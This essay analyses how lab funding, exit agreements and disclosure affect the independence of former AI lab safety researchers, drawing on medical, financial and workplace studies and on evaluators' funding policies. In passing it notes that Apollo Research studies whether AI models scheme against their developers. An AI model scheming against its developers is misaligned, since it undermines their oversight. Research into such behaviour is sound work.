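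A more recent study, *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors’ Positions on Harms of Varenicline* (2021), found much the same pattern in 221 opinion pieces about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Of the 80 with industry funding or an author who had ties to drug companies, 84 percent were positive about the drug's role in helping people quit, compared with 39 percent of the rest. The second figure fell to 33 percent when articles that disclosed nothing either way were excluded.

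The funding effect is less clear in medical guidelines, which tell doctors which treatments to use. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a 2020 systematic review found that favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely when there were conflicts of interest. The confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the result is compatible with a sizeable effect or none. Committees usually write guidelines, and other members may restrain a colleague with a financial interest, whereas a researcher blogging alone has no colleagues to do this.

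### Selection

Sponsors choose whom to pay, which weakens all these comparisons. In a hypothetical group of 100 doctors, half think a drug is safe and half don't. The company funds 40 of the believers and 10 of the doubters, and all 100 doctors write what they already thought. Supportive articles then come from 80 percent of the funded doctors and 20 percent of the unfunded ones. That gap is larger than the one in the varenicline study, even though the funding changed no one's opinion.

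*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes the Council for Tobacco Research, which tobacco companies set up to fund independent scientists. In 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers, more often than scientists, decided what to fund. These lawyers rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and looked for projects that might find another cause of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

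Many of the scientists funded by the tobacco industry probably did honest work, and the industry used their grants as proof of its good character. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the industry had supported.

Selection and influence can also happen together, and a study that compares people only once cannot separate them. Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiment avoids this problem because its anonymous sellers could not seek out choosers who already liked their product. Outside a laboratory, researchers can compare what the same person wrote before and after receiving money, or how that person treated the sponsor and other companies. If a funded doctor favors only the sponsor's drug, the money or the relationship behind it is a better explanation than a general fondness for drugs.

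### Credit analysts who joined the companies they rated

Studies of credit analysts come close to this second comparison. Credit rating agencies employ analysts to judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the analysts sometimes leave to work for a company they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, asked whether analysts were too generous to a company before joining it. The researchers measured how the gap between the agency's rating and another agency's rating of the same company changed as the analyst's move approached. If the company was simply doing well, both agencies should have noticed.

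The researchers found that the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but found no sign that they inflated the ratings of the other companies they covered. This makes it hard to blame general leniency. The inflated ratings also became less informative, judged by market measures of credit quality.

Selection could still explain part of the result. An analyst who sincerely admires a company may rate it highly and then be glad to work there, without having given the rating to get the job. But the analyst's enthusiasm would have misled investors anyway.

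Financial analysts who advise investors on shares behave similarly. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found that in the year before joining a company they covered, analysts biased their earnings forecasts, price targets and recommendations in ways that suggested they were trying to please it.

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found a more encouraging side to the revolving door. More accurate analysts at the rating agency Moody's were more likely to get jobs at prestigious investment banks that arranged the kind of deals Moody's rated. Kempf followed the careers of 245 analysts and 24,406 ratings they gave to complex financial products between 2000 and 2009. She measured each analyst's accuracy using the corrections that a separate Moody's team later made to ratings that had turned out wrong. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than peers was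 78 percent more likely to be hired by one of these banks, a difference of 5.5 percentage points.

Kempf also estimated that analysts' accuracy rose by around 40 percent for each standard deviation increase in the likelihood of a job at a bank. That likelihood rose, for example, when banks were hiring more people. The hope of a better job seems to have made analysts work harder, presumably because banks wanted competent people.

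But Kempf also found evidence of favouritism. Optimism about a particular bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of getting a job at that bank, although general optimism did not help analysts get hired. According to ProMarket, she argued that analysts rarely rate a future employer, so these cases may do little damage to ratings overall. Of the analysts she studied, 13 percent joined a prestigious bank whose deals they had personally rated.

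In all these studies, the tie is to a future employer. A researcher who has left an AI lab is tied to a former employer and no longer needs to impress anyone there to get a job. This changes if the researcher has a grant from the lab and hopes to renew it, and some researchers may also want to return. The comparison with analysts therefore fits researchers the lab still funds better than those it doesn't.

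If labs resemble the banks, they will want to fund rigorous researchers, and the prospect of a grant will encourage good work. A sponsored researcher could then become more careful and productive in general but less critical of the sponsor. Someone who judged them only by the quality of their papers would miss this leniency.

### Reviews of employers after three states limited silence

Exit agreements are a different restraint, and the best evidence on them comes from ordinary workplaces. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied what American workers wrote about their employers after three states restricted non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). The paper uses "NDA" to cover both confidentiality duties and non-disparagement clauses, because employers often combine the two.

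California and New Jersey changed their laws in 2019 to limit agreements that keep employees silent, and Illinois did so in 2020. California's law was the broadest. It barred employers from requiring people to promise silence about unlawful acts at work in order to get a job, raise or bonus, and it applied to agreements that people had already signed. New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. All three laws still let companies protect trade secrets.

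Sockin and colleagues used about 3.7 million reviews posted on the website Glassdoor between 2015 and mid-2021 to measure how ratings changed after each law took effect. They checked whether the change was larger in industries where more workers had signed NDAs, a share that ranged from 41 percent in construction to 70 percent in professional and technical services. They then subtracted the same difference in states that had not changed their laws. This removes the effects of anything that affected a whole state, such as new training on harassment, or an industry across the country. Comparing companies with and without NDAs would not have worked, because industries that used more NDAs had better ratings but also employed more skilled people, who may have had better jobs.

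In an industry with average use of NDAs, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars, or about 5 percent of the overall average of about 3.5 out of 5. One-star reviews became 16 percent more common and five-star reviews 14.5 percent less common. Workers wrote 8 percent more about the disadvantages of their jobs, and mentions of harassment and similar behaviour rose by 22 percent. Sockin and colleagues published a revised version in 2026 with slightly larger effects. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that ratings fell by about 6 percent, mostly at companies whose ratings were already low, and that the sections on advantages stayed the same length. If workers had merely started writing longer reviews, the sections on advantages should have grown too.

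The laws mainly freed people to discuss unlawful conduct, but workers also gave lower marks in areas such as career opportunities and senior management. They may have been holding back more than their contracts required. Or those who could finally write about harassment may have given the company bad marks for everything else too.

Workers also became about 20 percent less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job title, which suggests that they had feared retaliation even though the website's reviews are anonymous. Former lab employees sign the essays they publish, so a promise of silence might well restrain them more than it restrained these workers.

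The laws came soon after the #MeToo movement drew attention to agreements that concealed sexual harassment. Sockin and colleagues attributed 20 to 30 percent of the effects on ratings and on hiding personal details to news coverage. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein also lowered ratings for a time, more than a year before any of the laws took effect. People may therefore have written more freely partly because others were doing so. The study period also includes the start of the pandemic, which could have distorted the results if it hit industries where NDAs are common particularly hard in those three states.

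*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, found that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs. If so, worse workplaces are unlikely to explain the falling ratings, and the improvements may have hidden some of the newly released criticism. Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited in *Building Human Capital*, found a substantial rise in workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers, which also suggests that people spoke up more.

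These studies are good evidence that agreements of this kind keep true and useful criticism from the public. They provide little evidence about grants, because nobody was paying the reviewers to do independent work.

### Technology companies and AI academics

The Grey Hoodie Project extends the comparison with tobacco companies to AI. Abdalla and Abdalla identified four things tobacco companies gained by funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over the universities' events and decisions, influence over which questions individual scientists studied, and a way to find sympathetic academics. They then looked for similar behaviour by 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

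Some of their evidence comes from conferences. At least two of the companies had sponsored NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, at the highest level every year since 2015. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who was, or had recently been, affiliated with one of the 14 companies. The exception was a workshop on finance that featured the heads of AI at big banks. A smaller conference on the social effects of technology, now called FAccT, had taken money from Google in each of its first three years.

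These figures show how close the companies were to the field, but not whether their money affected anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conference findings of funded and unfunded academics. The companies also employed many leading machine learning researchers, so a workshop might have an organiser from Google simply because that person knew the subject. The evidence is old by the standards of AI, and much of it is about academics, who usually have a university salary to fall back on.

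When some readers objected that peer review would catch biased work, Abdalla and Abdalla replied that medicine had peer review too, and that public health researchers had never thought it solved the problem of tobacco money. The Cochrane review supports them, because standard checks on methods did not explain the bias in drug trials. Peer review also doesn't cover essays that researchers publish on blogs or decide not to write.

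Another objection is that the comparison with tobacco assumes bad intentions. We know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that the incentives would distort research whether or not technology companies meant to distort it. They did not claim that the companies meant to, since they had no way to prove it. They also pointed out that Google had used similar reasoning when it questioned a campaign group's research because Oracle, Google's rival, funded the group.

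The comparison is also weaker for AI safety because it is much less clear which conclusions suit an AI lab. A cigarette company always benefits from a study that finds smoking harmless. A report that a lab's latest model is dangerous might delay a launch, but a warning that AI in general will soon be extremely powerful could impress investors, and a call for strict regulation might hurt smaller competitors more than the lab. A sponsored researcher could therefore sound very alarmed about AI while criticizing the sponsor only mildly. Any study of the funding effect in this field would have to count criticism of the company separately from worry about the technology.

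### The missing comparison among people who leave labs

The sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to AI, because a former safety employee's work differs from testing a drug or rating a company's credit, and the employee may have resigned on principle. The medical studies still give readers a reason to be careful with a sponsored researcher's favourable conclusions. Even if selection explains the whole pattern, a one-sided group of writers misleads the public.

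How to fix the problem depends on its cause. If money changes what people write, a grant with better terms might help. If labs mainly sponsor people who already agree with them, the public would still hear mostly from those people even if the terms were perfect, so someone other than the labs would have to choose the recipients.

In at least one reported case, a sponsor punished criticism. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Imperial Tobacco had regularly funded an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty, but withheld the money after law students there helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A nonprofit with a lab's grant might similarly worry about losing funding over what its junior staff post online. One case doesn't tell us how often this happens, but it gives that worry some basis.

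Nobody appears to have compared what sponsored and unsponsored people say about the AI lab they left. Brundage's offer is the only one on the public record, so there is no group of sponsored leavers to study. Researchers who studied analysts had better data, partly because a 2010 US law required rating agencies to disclose when analysts moved to organisations they had helped to rate. AI labs have no similar duty to disclose which former employees they support.

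Even complete disclosure might not be enough to show whether sponsorship affects what former safety researchers say. If sponsorship made as large a difference as ties to drug companies did in the varenicline study, a comparison of sponsored and unsponsored researchers could probably detect it with about 20 people in each group. If it raised the share of mild statements from 50 to 67 percent, a difference like the one the Cochrane review found, the comparison would need about 130 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Few labs have lost that many safety researchers, let alone sponsored that many.

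A smaller study could borrow Cornaggia and colleagues' method. Suppose two labs release models in the same month and several former employees, some of them sponsored, comment on both. Other researchers could remove company and author names and ask independent experts to score how severe each comment was. If people sponsored by one lab were consistently easier on that lab than unsponsored commentators were, but just as hard on the other, a generally mild temperament could not explain the difference. Comparing their comments with what they wrote before the grant would help rule out an old fondness for their former employer. But the experts could score only published comments, so the study would miss anyone who chose to say nothing about the sponsor's model.

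## What disclosing the funding does and does not fix

Since nobody has measured how much a lab's money changes what former employees write, readers need at least to know that the money exists. Disclosure is the usual response to a conflict of interest, and it places little burden on the researcher, who can keep the grant. How much disclosure helps depends on what it includes and what readers can do with the information.

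### What a full disclosure would contain

A note that a lab "supports" a nonprofit's work could mean that the nonprofit received $1,000 of API credits or that it would close without the lab's funding. A full disclosure would therefore give both the amount and the share of the nonprofit's budget it covers.

A useful disclosure would also give the date the funding ends and the date the lab decides whether to renew it, since the pressure to stay quiet may be greatest just before that decision. It should include credits and early model access, even though no money changes hands, and whether the lab can withdraw them without notice.

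The disclosure should also mention any shares the researcher still holds in the lab. An exact figure would be intrusive, but a rough fraction of the researcher's savings would be enough. The disclosure should also state whether the lab can review drafts, and whether the researcher still owes it a duty of confidentiality or is bound by a non-disparagement clause. Readers can tell from these obligations which subjects the researcher may be unable to discuss at all.

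A nonprofit could disclose all of this in a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "The lab pays us $1 million a year, half our budget, until June 2028, and will decide in March 2028 whether to renew. It gives us access to test its models before release and can end that access at any time. It does not review our drafts. Our director's shares in the lab make up about a third of her savings. She must keep the lab's secrets but has not promised to avoid criticising it."

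### Reading silence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of something after new evidence arrives. Here it shows how a reader should interpret a researcher's silence about one of a lab's practices:

P(unsafe | silence) = P(silence | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(silence)

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 200 practices and half of them are unsafe. An unsponsored researcher who examines them all criticises 90 percent of the unsafe ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the safe ones. A sponsored researcher has the same opinions, but sponsorship suppresses half of all the criticisms.

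| Researcher's response | Unsafe practices | Safe practices | Chance that the practice is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsponsored, criticises | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Unsponsored, silent | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Sponsored, criticises | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Sponsored, silent | 55 | 95 | 37% |

When the unsponsored researcher says nothing about a practice, a reader can be fairly confident that it is safe. The sponsored researcher says nothing about 150 practices, of which 55 are unsafe, so the chance that any one of them is unsafe is about 37 percent. But the sponsored researcher's criticisms are as likely to be accurate as the unsponsored researcher's, because the suppression removed half of the accurate criticisms and half of the mistaken ones.

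Sponsorship therefore mainly makes a researcher's silence and reassurance less informative. If the sponsored researcher called every uncriticised practice safe, 37 percent of those practices would still be unsafe. Based on the example, a sponsored researcher's criticism of the sponsor deserves about as much attention as anyone else's, yet many people dismiss everything a sponsored researcher writes. Criticism of a rival lab is different because it might please the sponsor.

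A published criticism keeps the same value as evidence only if the researcher drops accurate and mistaken criticisms at the same rate. Suppose she checks criticisms of her sponsor with special care, and 8 of the 50 she drops are mistaken. Of the 50 she publishes, 48 are then accurate, so a practice she criticizes has a 96 percent chance of being unsafe. If she instead drops 50 accurate ones, because those would hurt the lab most, the chance is 80 percent. In both cases, her silence is less informative than an unsponsored researcher's.

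### The rate of suppression

To use the example, a reader has to know s, the fraction of criticisms that the sponsorship suppresses. If the researcher doesn't criticize a practice, the chance that it is unsafe is (0.1 + 0.9s) / (1 + s). That chance is 26 percent if sponsorship suppresses a quarter of criticisms and 44 percent if it suppresses three quarters. If it suppresses all of them, the chance is 50 percent, and the reader learns nothing from the researcher's silence.

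Readers can't determine s even from the full disclosure described above. It helps them see that 10 percent is probably too low, but two sensible readers could still settle on 20 percent and 40 percent. The researcher may not know the answer either. A statement that the funding has not affected the work hardly helps, because a researcher who had been influenced without noticing would write the same thing.

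Knowing s would not reveal the missing criticisms. A reader who knew that s was one half could assign the right probability of being unsafe to each of the 150 practices, but would still not know which 55 were unsafe. The unsponsored researcher would have pointed out 45 of them.

### Agreements that forbid any mention of themselves

Disclosure fails when the agreement itself is secret, as OpenAI's old exit agreement was. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post published soon after the agreement became public in 2024, estimated that over 500 people might have signed it and found only five who had publicly reported being released from it. Some former employees were by then working on AI policy or safety evaluations, and outsiders could easily have taken their silence to mean that they had no serious complaints.

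Secrecy also hurts people who signed nothing. Suppose one researcher in the example is free and another is secretly bound by an agreement that suppresses half of her criticisms, and readers can't tell which is which. Silence from either one leaves a 26 percent chance that a practice is unsafe. If readers had known the free researcher was free, her silence would have left a 10 percent chance.

The post proposed a remedy based on "warrant canaries", statements by companies that they have never received a secret order to hand over customer data. A company that receives such an order removes the statement, so customers can infer that it may have received one. Former OpenAI employees who were not under the agreement would likewise be asked to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. One person's silence would be weak evidence, since that person might never have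 seen the request. One commenter also warned that a private contract might be able to require false statements, so a future agreement could make people deny signing it.

Even former employees released from the agreement did not always feel free to disclose it. One wrote in the comments that OpenAI had freed him from the ban on criticism but, as he read the email, not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. He thought he couldn't announce his release because that would reveal the agreement, so he asked the company for permission and said nothing until he received it.

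A funding agreement can also bar the recipient from naming the funder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of them, when earlier models had managed less than 2 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the test and that mathematicians who contributed problems had not known. The complaint was raised in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied to it that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who paid and that OpenAI could see much of the dataset. He said Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable condition.

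Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI on the day of the o3 announcement, in a revised version of its paper that thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark". The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to many of the solutions, both of which readers needed to know to judge o3's score. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the benchmark material.

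### Experiments on advisers who disclosed a conflict

Even when a disclosure is honest and clear, people may respond to it badly. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), an experiment in which students guessed the value of the coins in six jars. Each "estimator" received written advice from an "adviser" who had examined the jar closely, then saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while two other groups earned more when it was too high. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold print under the advice disclosed how the adviser was paid.

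Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for the 147 participants. The jars contained $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

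Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers inflated their advice by $7.10 over their own private estimates when their conflict of interest was disclosed, compared with $3.32 when it was hidden. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the added inflation. Their errors grew significantly, and they earned less, though the drop in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

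Cain and his colleagues gave two explanations. Under "moral licensing", advisers feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. Under "strategic exaggeration", they inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it.

The coin-jar experiment was flawed because students tended to guess too low even without a conflict of interest, so inflated advice sometimes brought an estimator closer to the truth, and a sensible discount could make the guess worse. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand about $255,000. This time the disclosure led estimators to discount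 the advice significantly, and in the right direction, but the advice was about $19,000 higher than when the conflict was hidden. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested the two explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

Later studies found conditions under which disclosure works better. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, replicated the harmful effect, then found that it shrank or reversed once advisers gained experience and had reputations to protect. Other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when the audience could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. Many of Koch and Schmidt's advisers gave figures outside the narrow range they knew to be true, and feedback then exposed them as liars. When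 a doctor with ties to a drug company gives biased advice, the advice may be sincere, and usually nobody can prove otherwise.

Former safety researchers resemble the doctor more than the exposed liar. They care about their reputations, but they are unlikely to become known for leaving things out, because nobody later announces which criticisms were missing. These experiments measured exaggerated advice, so they don't show directly whether disclosure encourages silence. It might, because a researcher who has disclosed the grant could feel that readers have had fair warning and that a few omissions matter less.

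Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people trust an adviser less, even when the advice is good. Sah and Feiler (2020) called this a "disclosure penalty" in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, which reports six experiments with 1,766 people. They also described an "altruistic signal", which an adviser can send by recommending something against their disclosed interest. A sponsored researcher who criticises the sponsor may therefore gain credibility by mentioning the grant in the same essay.

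*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain. According to Cain and Banker, this pressure weakens when people can decline quietly. An official in a meeting with the researcher can't decline as quietly as someone reading an essay at home.

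Disclosure seems most useful before anyone accepts the money. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. A researcher who knows that readers will see every term of a grant may negotiate better terms or decline the grant.

### Medical journals and AI researchers

Medical journals have standardised disclosure through a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors must report all support for the work, however long ago it began, and other relationships from the past 36 months, as ACNR's *Author Disclosure* sets out. The form defines relationships broadly, so an author writing about high blood pressure should list ties to every maker of drugs for it, even if the article mentions none of those drugs. By the same standard, an author writing about safety tests for AI models would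 list ties to every lab whose models might need such tests. EASE's *Declaration of competing interests* advises authors to declare anything they are unsure about.

The form covers non-cash support as well as money. An older version, which ICMJE (2020) used for its own editors' disclosures, counted equipment, travel and help with writing, so API credits and early model access would presumably qualify. But a completed form published by the Dutch medical journal NTvG has no column for the amount. It has columns for the company's name and for comments, such as whether the money went to the author or an institution. An author can therefore complete it correctly without revealing that a company pays half of their budget.

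AI researchers often publish on blogs, where no editor requires a disclosure form. The table compares the disclosures required on the ICMJE form with those that two former lab employees volunteered in their departure posts.

| Item | ICMJE form | Brundage, 2024 | Benton, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of support | Asked | Named OpenAI as offering it | Named METR as next employer |
| Amount and share of budget | Not asked | Not given | Not given |
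| End or renewal date | Not asked | Not given | Not given |
| Credits and model access | Asked, as non-cash support | Both mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Shares in the lab | Asked | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sponsor's review of drafts | No separate question | None, by OpenAI's assurance | Not mentioned |
| Surviving promises to the lab | Not asked | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The comparison is a little unfair to both men. Brundage had only an offer and may not have known its final terms, and Benton had no known sponsorship to disclose. By thanking Altman and Jason Kwon for their comments, Brundage also let readers know that two of OpenAI's leaders had seen drafts, which the form would not have required him to disclose.

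Beth Barnes, METR's head of research and a former OpenAI employee, offers a better model in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. She wrote that she had signed the exit agreement, and that OpenAI had recently emailed her to say it would release her from the ban on criticism, though she was unsure of the email's legal status. She had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. In 2021 she had also made a binding pledge to donate 80 percent of it.

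Barnes then described pressures that standard disclosure forms don't cover. She thought the agreement had probably affected her a little, mainly because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps promises and can handle confidential information. But she considered other pressures more important, including confidentiality duties and the labs' informal powers, such as becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. A researcher with no grant, shares or exit agreement could truthfully leave a disclosure form blank and still face some of these pressures.

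Disclosure is even less certain in interviews and testimony. Readers of Coxon's interview with Axios, for example, could not learn how many OpenAI shares he still owned. In the US House of Representatives, witnesses from outside government must disclose federal grants and foreign government payments related to the hearing, but they don't have to disclose a grant from an AI company. A sponsored researcher could testify about the sponsor's safety practices without mentioning the money, unless a committee member asked about it.

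## Rules that would protect a sponsored researcher's independence

Disclosing a lab's funding informs readers but leaves the researcher just as dependent on the money. Other rules address that dependence by requiring researchers to refuse the money, fix its terms in advance or put someone else in charge of it. AI evaluation groups already follow some of these rules, and accountants and civil servants have had stricter versions for decades.

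### Refusing lab money

METR has one of the strictest policies. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* also excludes donations made by employees of the leading labs or at their direction. Barnes had earlier described METR as open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

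The ban covers money but not free use of models. METR relies on "significant free tokens" (the units in which labs measure and price model use) for evaluations, research and engineering. METR says Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have supplied tokens and access.

Because METR refuses money from labs, no lab can stop its salaries, though a lab could still withdraw its access to unreleased models. Refusing money doesn't remove the need for legal promises. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for material that includes non-public model access and its relationships with labs. A researcher who has never taken money from a lab may still know things she has promised not to publish.

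If TBPN Digest is right, Brundage's institute, AVERI, has nearly the same funding policy as METR, accepting credits from labs but not cash. AVERI is less strict than METR about donations from lab staff, and Brundage said some of its donors were lab employees.

Refusing a lab's support is expensive. Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limits METR's recruiting, and Kahn noted that people with the skills to audit a lab often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. Someone could reasonably object that refusal leaves outside researchers with less money and less access to the newest models, and that a slightly compromised researcher who understands the latest system is more useful than an independent one who doesn't.

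METR's experience suggests that the objection is weaker for money than for access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside the labs, although none of them was paying METR. But METR was already well known, unlike a researcher who has just left a lab. She may find philanthropic money, as Rishub Jain did after leaving Google DeepMind, but only the lab can give her access to its unreleased models. If she accepts that access but refuses the lab's money, as METR and AVERI do, at least her salary won't depend on the lab.

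### Charging labs for the work

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, takes nearly the opposite approach. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks clients to pay fair market value for its work. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a lab take no part in evaluating it.

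Apollo therefore treats a grant as more dangerous than a fee, which makes some sense. An evaluator paid the going rate for its work has less reason to feel grateful than one that receives a gift. But an evaluator that lives on fees needs the next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that banning result-dependent pay is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. It favours payment models that don't make auditors depend directly on the companies they audit, and calls for progress on this by the end of 2026.

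Other groups charge companies for some work and publish their conditions for doing so. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It states in every public report whether the company covered the cost. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, charges companies market rates where practical so that it doesn't subsidise them, according to *We are committed to transparency*.

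| Organisation | Money from labs | Free credits or access | Gifts from lab employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| AVERI | Avoided | Credits accepted | Accepted, except from executives |
| Apollo Research | Fees only, no grants | Not stated | Not stated |
| SecureBio | Costs of some assessments | Pre-release access accepted | Accepted |
| FAR.AI | Consulting fees, up to a cap | Not stated | Not stated |

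For a former employee, the equivalent of a fee is a consulting contract, but the lab decides what work to buy and is unlikely to commission a study of its own launch decisions. Consultants also tend to learn new confidential information. FAR.AI says non-disclosure agreements often prevent it from commenting publicly on its tests of unreleased models. But it refuses any agreement that would limit what it can say about models already available to the public, and a departing researcher could ask for the same condition.

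### Payments the lab cannot stop

A researcher who accepts a grant from a lab is safer if the lab can't reconsider it. American accounting rules contain a useful precedent, covering partners who leave an audit firm to run the finances of a company it audits while the firm still owes them a pension. If the pension rose with the firm's profits, the former partner would have a reason to keep the firm well paid, and the firm might audit an old colleague less strictly.

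Suppose a former partner of an audit firm takes an accounting or financial oversight job at a company the firm audits. Under the SEC's Rule 2-01, the firm does not count as independent of that company unless the former partner has no influence over the firm and no capital left in it. The firm may make only regular payments of a fixed dollar amount to the former partner, which can't depend on the firm's revenue, profits or earnings. It must have fully funded those payments in advance through a retirement plan or a trust. If the company is publicly traded, members of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior finance job there.

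A lab's grant could work in much the same way. Fixing the amount would give the researcher no stake in the lab's valuation, and setting aside the full sum at the start would prevent an annoyed manager from cancelling next year's instalment. The lab should hand the money over completely, for example to an independent charity that pays the researcher's salary. If the lab instead used a rabbi trust, the kind mentioned in the SEC's rule, its creditors could claim the money in a bankruptcy, so the researcher would still have some reason to hope that the lab stays solvent.

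The comparison with accounting has limits. An audit firm pays a retired partner who now works at the company it audits, while a lab's grant goes to the person scrutinizing the lab, which is more worrying. A pension is also deferred pay for past work, so the retired partner has no reason to feel grateful for it and doesn't have to apply to renew it. An audit firm that breaks the rule can face penalties and lose the client, but nobody checks the terms on which a lab funds a former employee.

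A lab may reasonably dislike this safeguard because, once it has paid for three years in advance, it can do nothing if the researcher produces poor work or none. It may therefore offer a smaller grant. The agreement could let the lab recover money after fraud, provided that someone other than the lab decides whether fraud occurred.

Early payment doesn't help if the contract restricts publication, so the agreement also has to exclude pre-publication review and any non-disparagement clause. This removes the legal promise, and a lab that has no plans to silence anyone loses almost nothing by agreeing to it. Confidential information is harder to handle, because a lab may reasonably want to keep it out of print. SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication so they can point out confidential business information. The developers have no authority to remove an unfavourable result,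 and if SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

### A cap on one sponsor's share

A cap on the share of an organization's revenue that comes from labs limits how much damage a lab could do by withdrawing its funding. FAR.AI allows at most 10 percent of its annual revenue to come from for-profit AI developers, including money from charities acting on their behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual benchmark in accounting for concern about dependence on one client is 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. They think AI auditors might need a higher limit because there are so few leading labs to work for.

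In the earlier example of a nonprofit that got half its budget from a lab, the expected cost of speaking was $600,000. Capping the lab's share at 10 percent would reduce that cost to $120,000. The researcher would then publish the essay on weak safety tests, which she valued at $200,000, but she still wouldn't criticize the misleading chart.

A cap on the share of funding that comes from a lab suits an established organisation much better than a researcher who has just resigned. If a lab offers her $300,000, she would have to raise more than $2.7 million elsewhere to stay under 10 percent, and someone who could raise that much would have little need for the lab's money. A cap would make more sense from the second or third year, after she has had time to find other donors.

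It also matters whether the cap applies to each lab separately or to all labs combined. If five labs each supplied 10 percent of the budget, none could do much harm alone, and an essay criticising one would probably not upset the other four. But all five, which together supply half the budget, might object to a report calling for a long halt to AI development. FAR.AI avoids this problem by capping its total revenue from for-profit developers. A cap on revenue may still not count free credits and early access, so a stricter version would at least include credits at their list price.

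### Access for everyone who qualifies

Early model access is hard to cap or provide in advance, but a lab can make it less of a favour by giving it to every qualified researcher on the same published terms. The European Union has moved in this direction. Kahn reported that its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, calls on labs whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. A researcher given access under such rules has less reason to feel grateful, and the lab would find it harder to exclude her over a critical essay.

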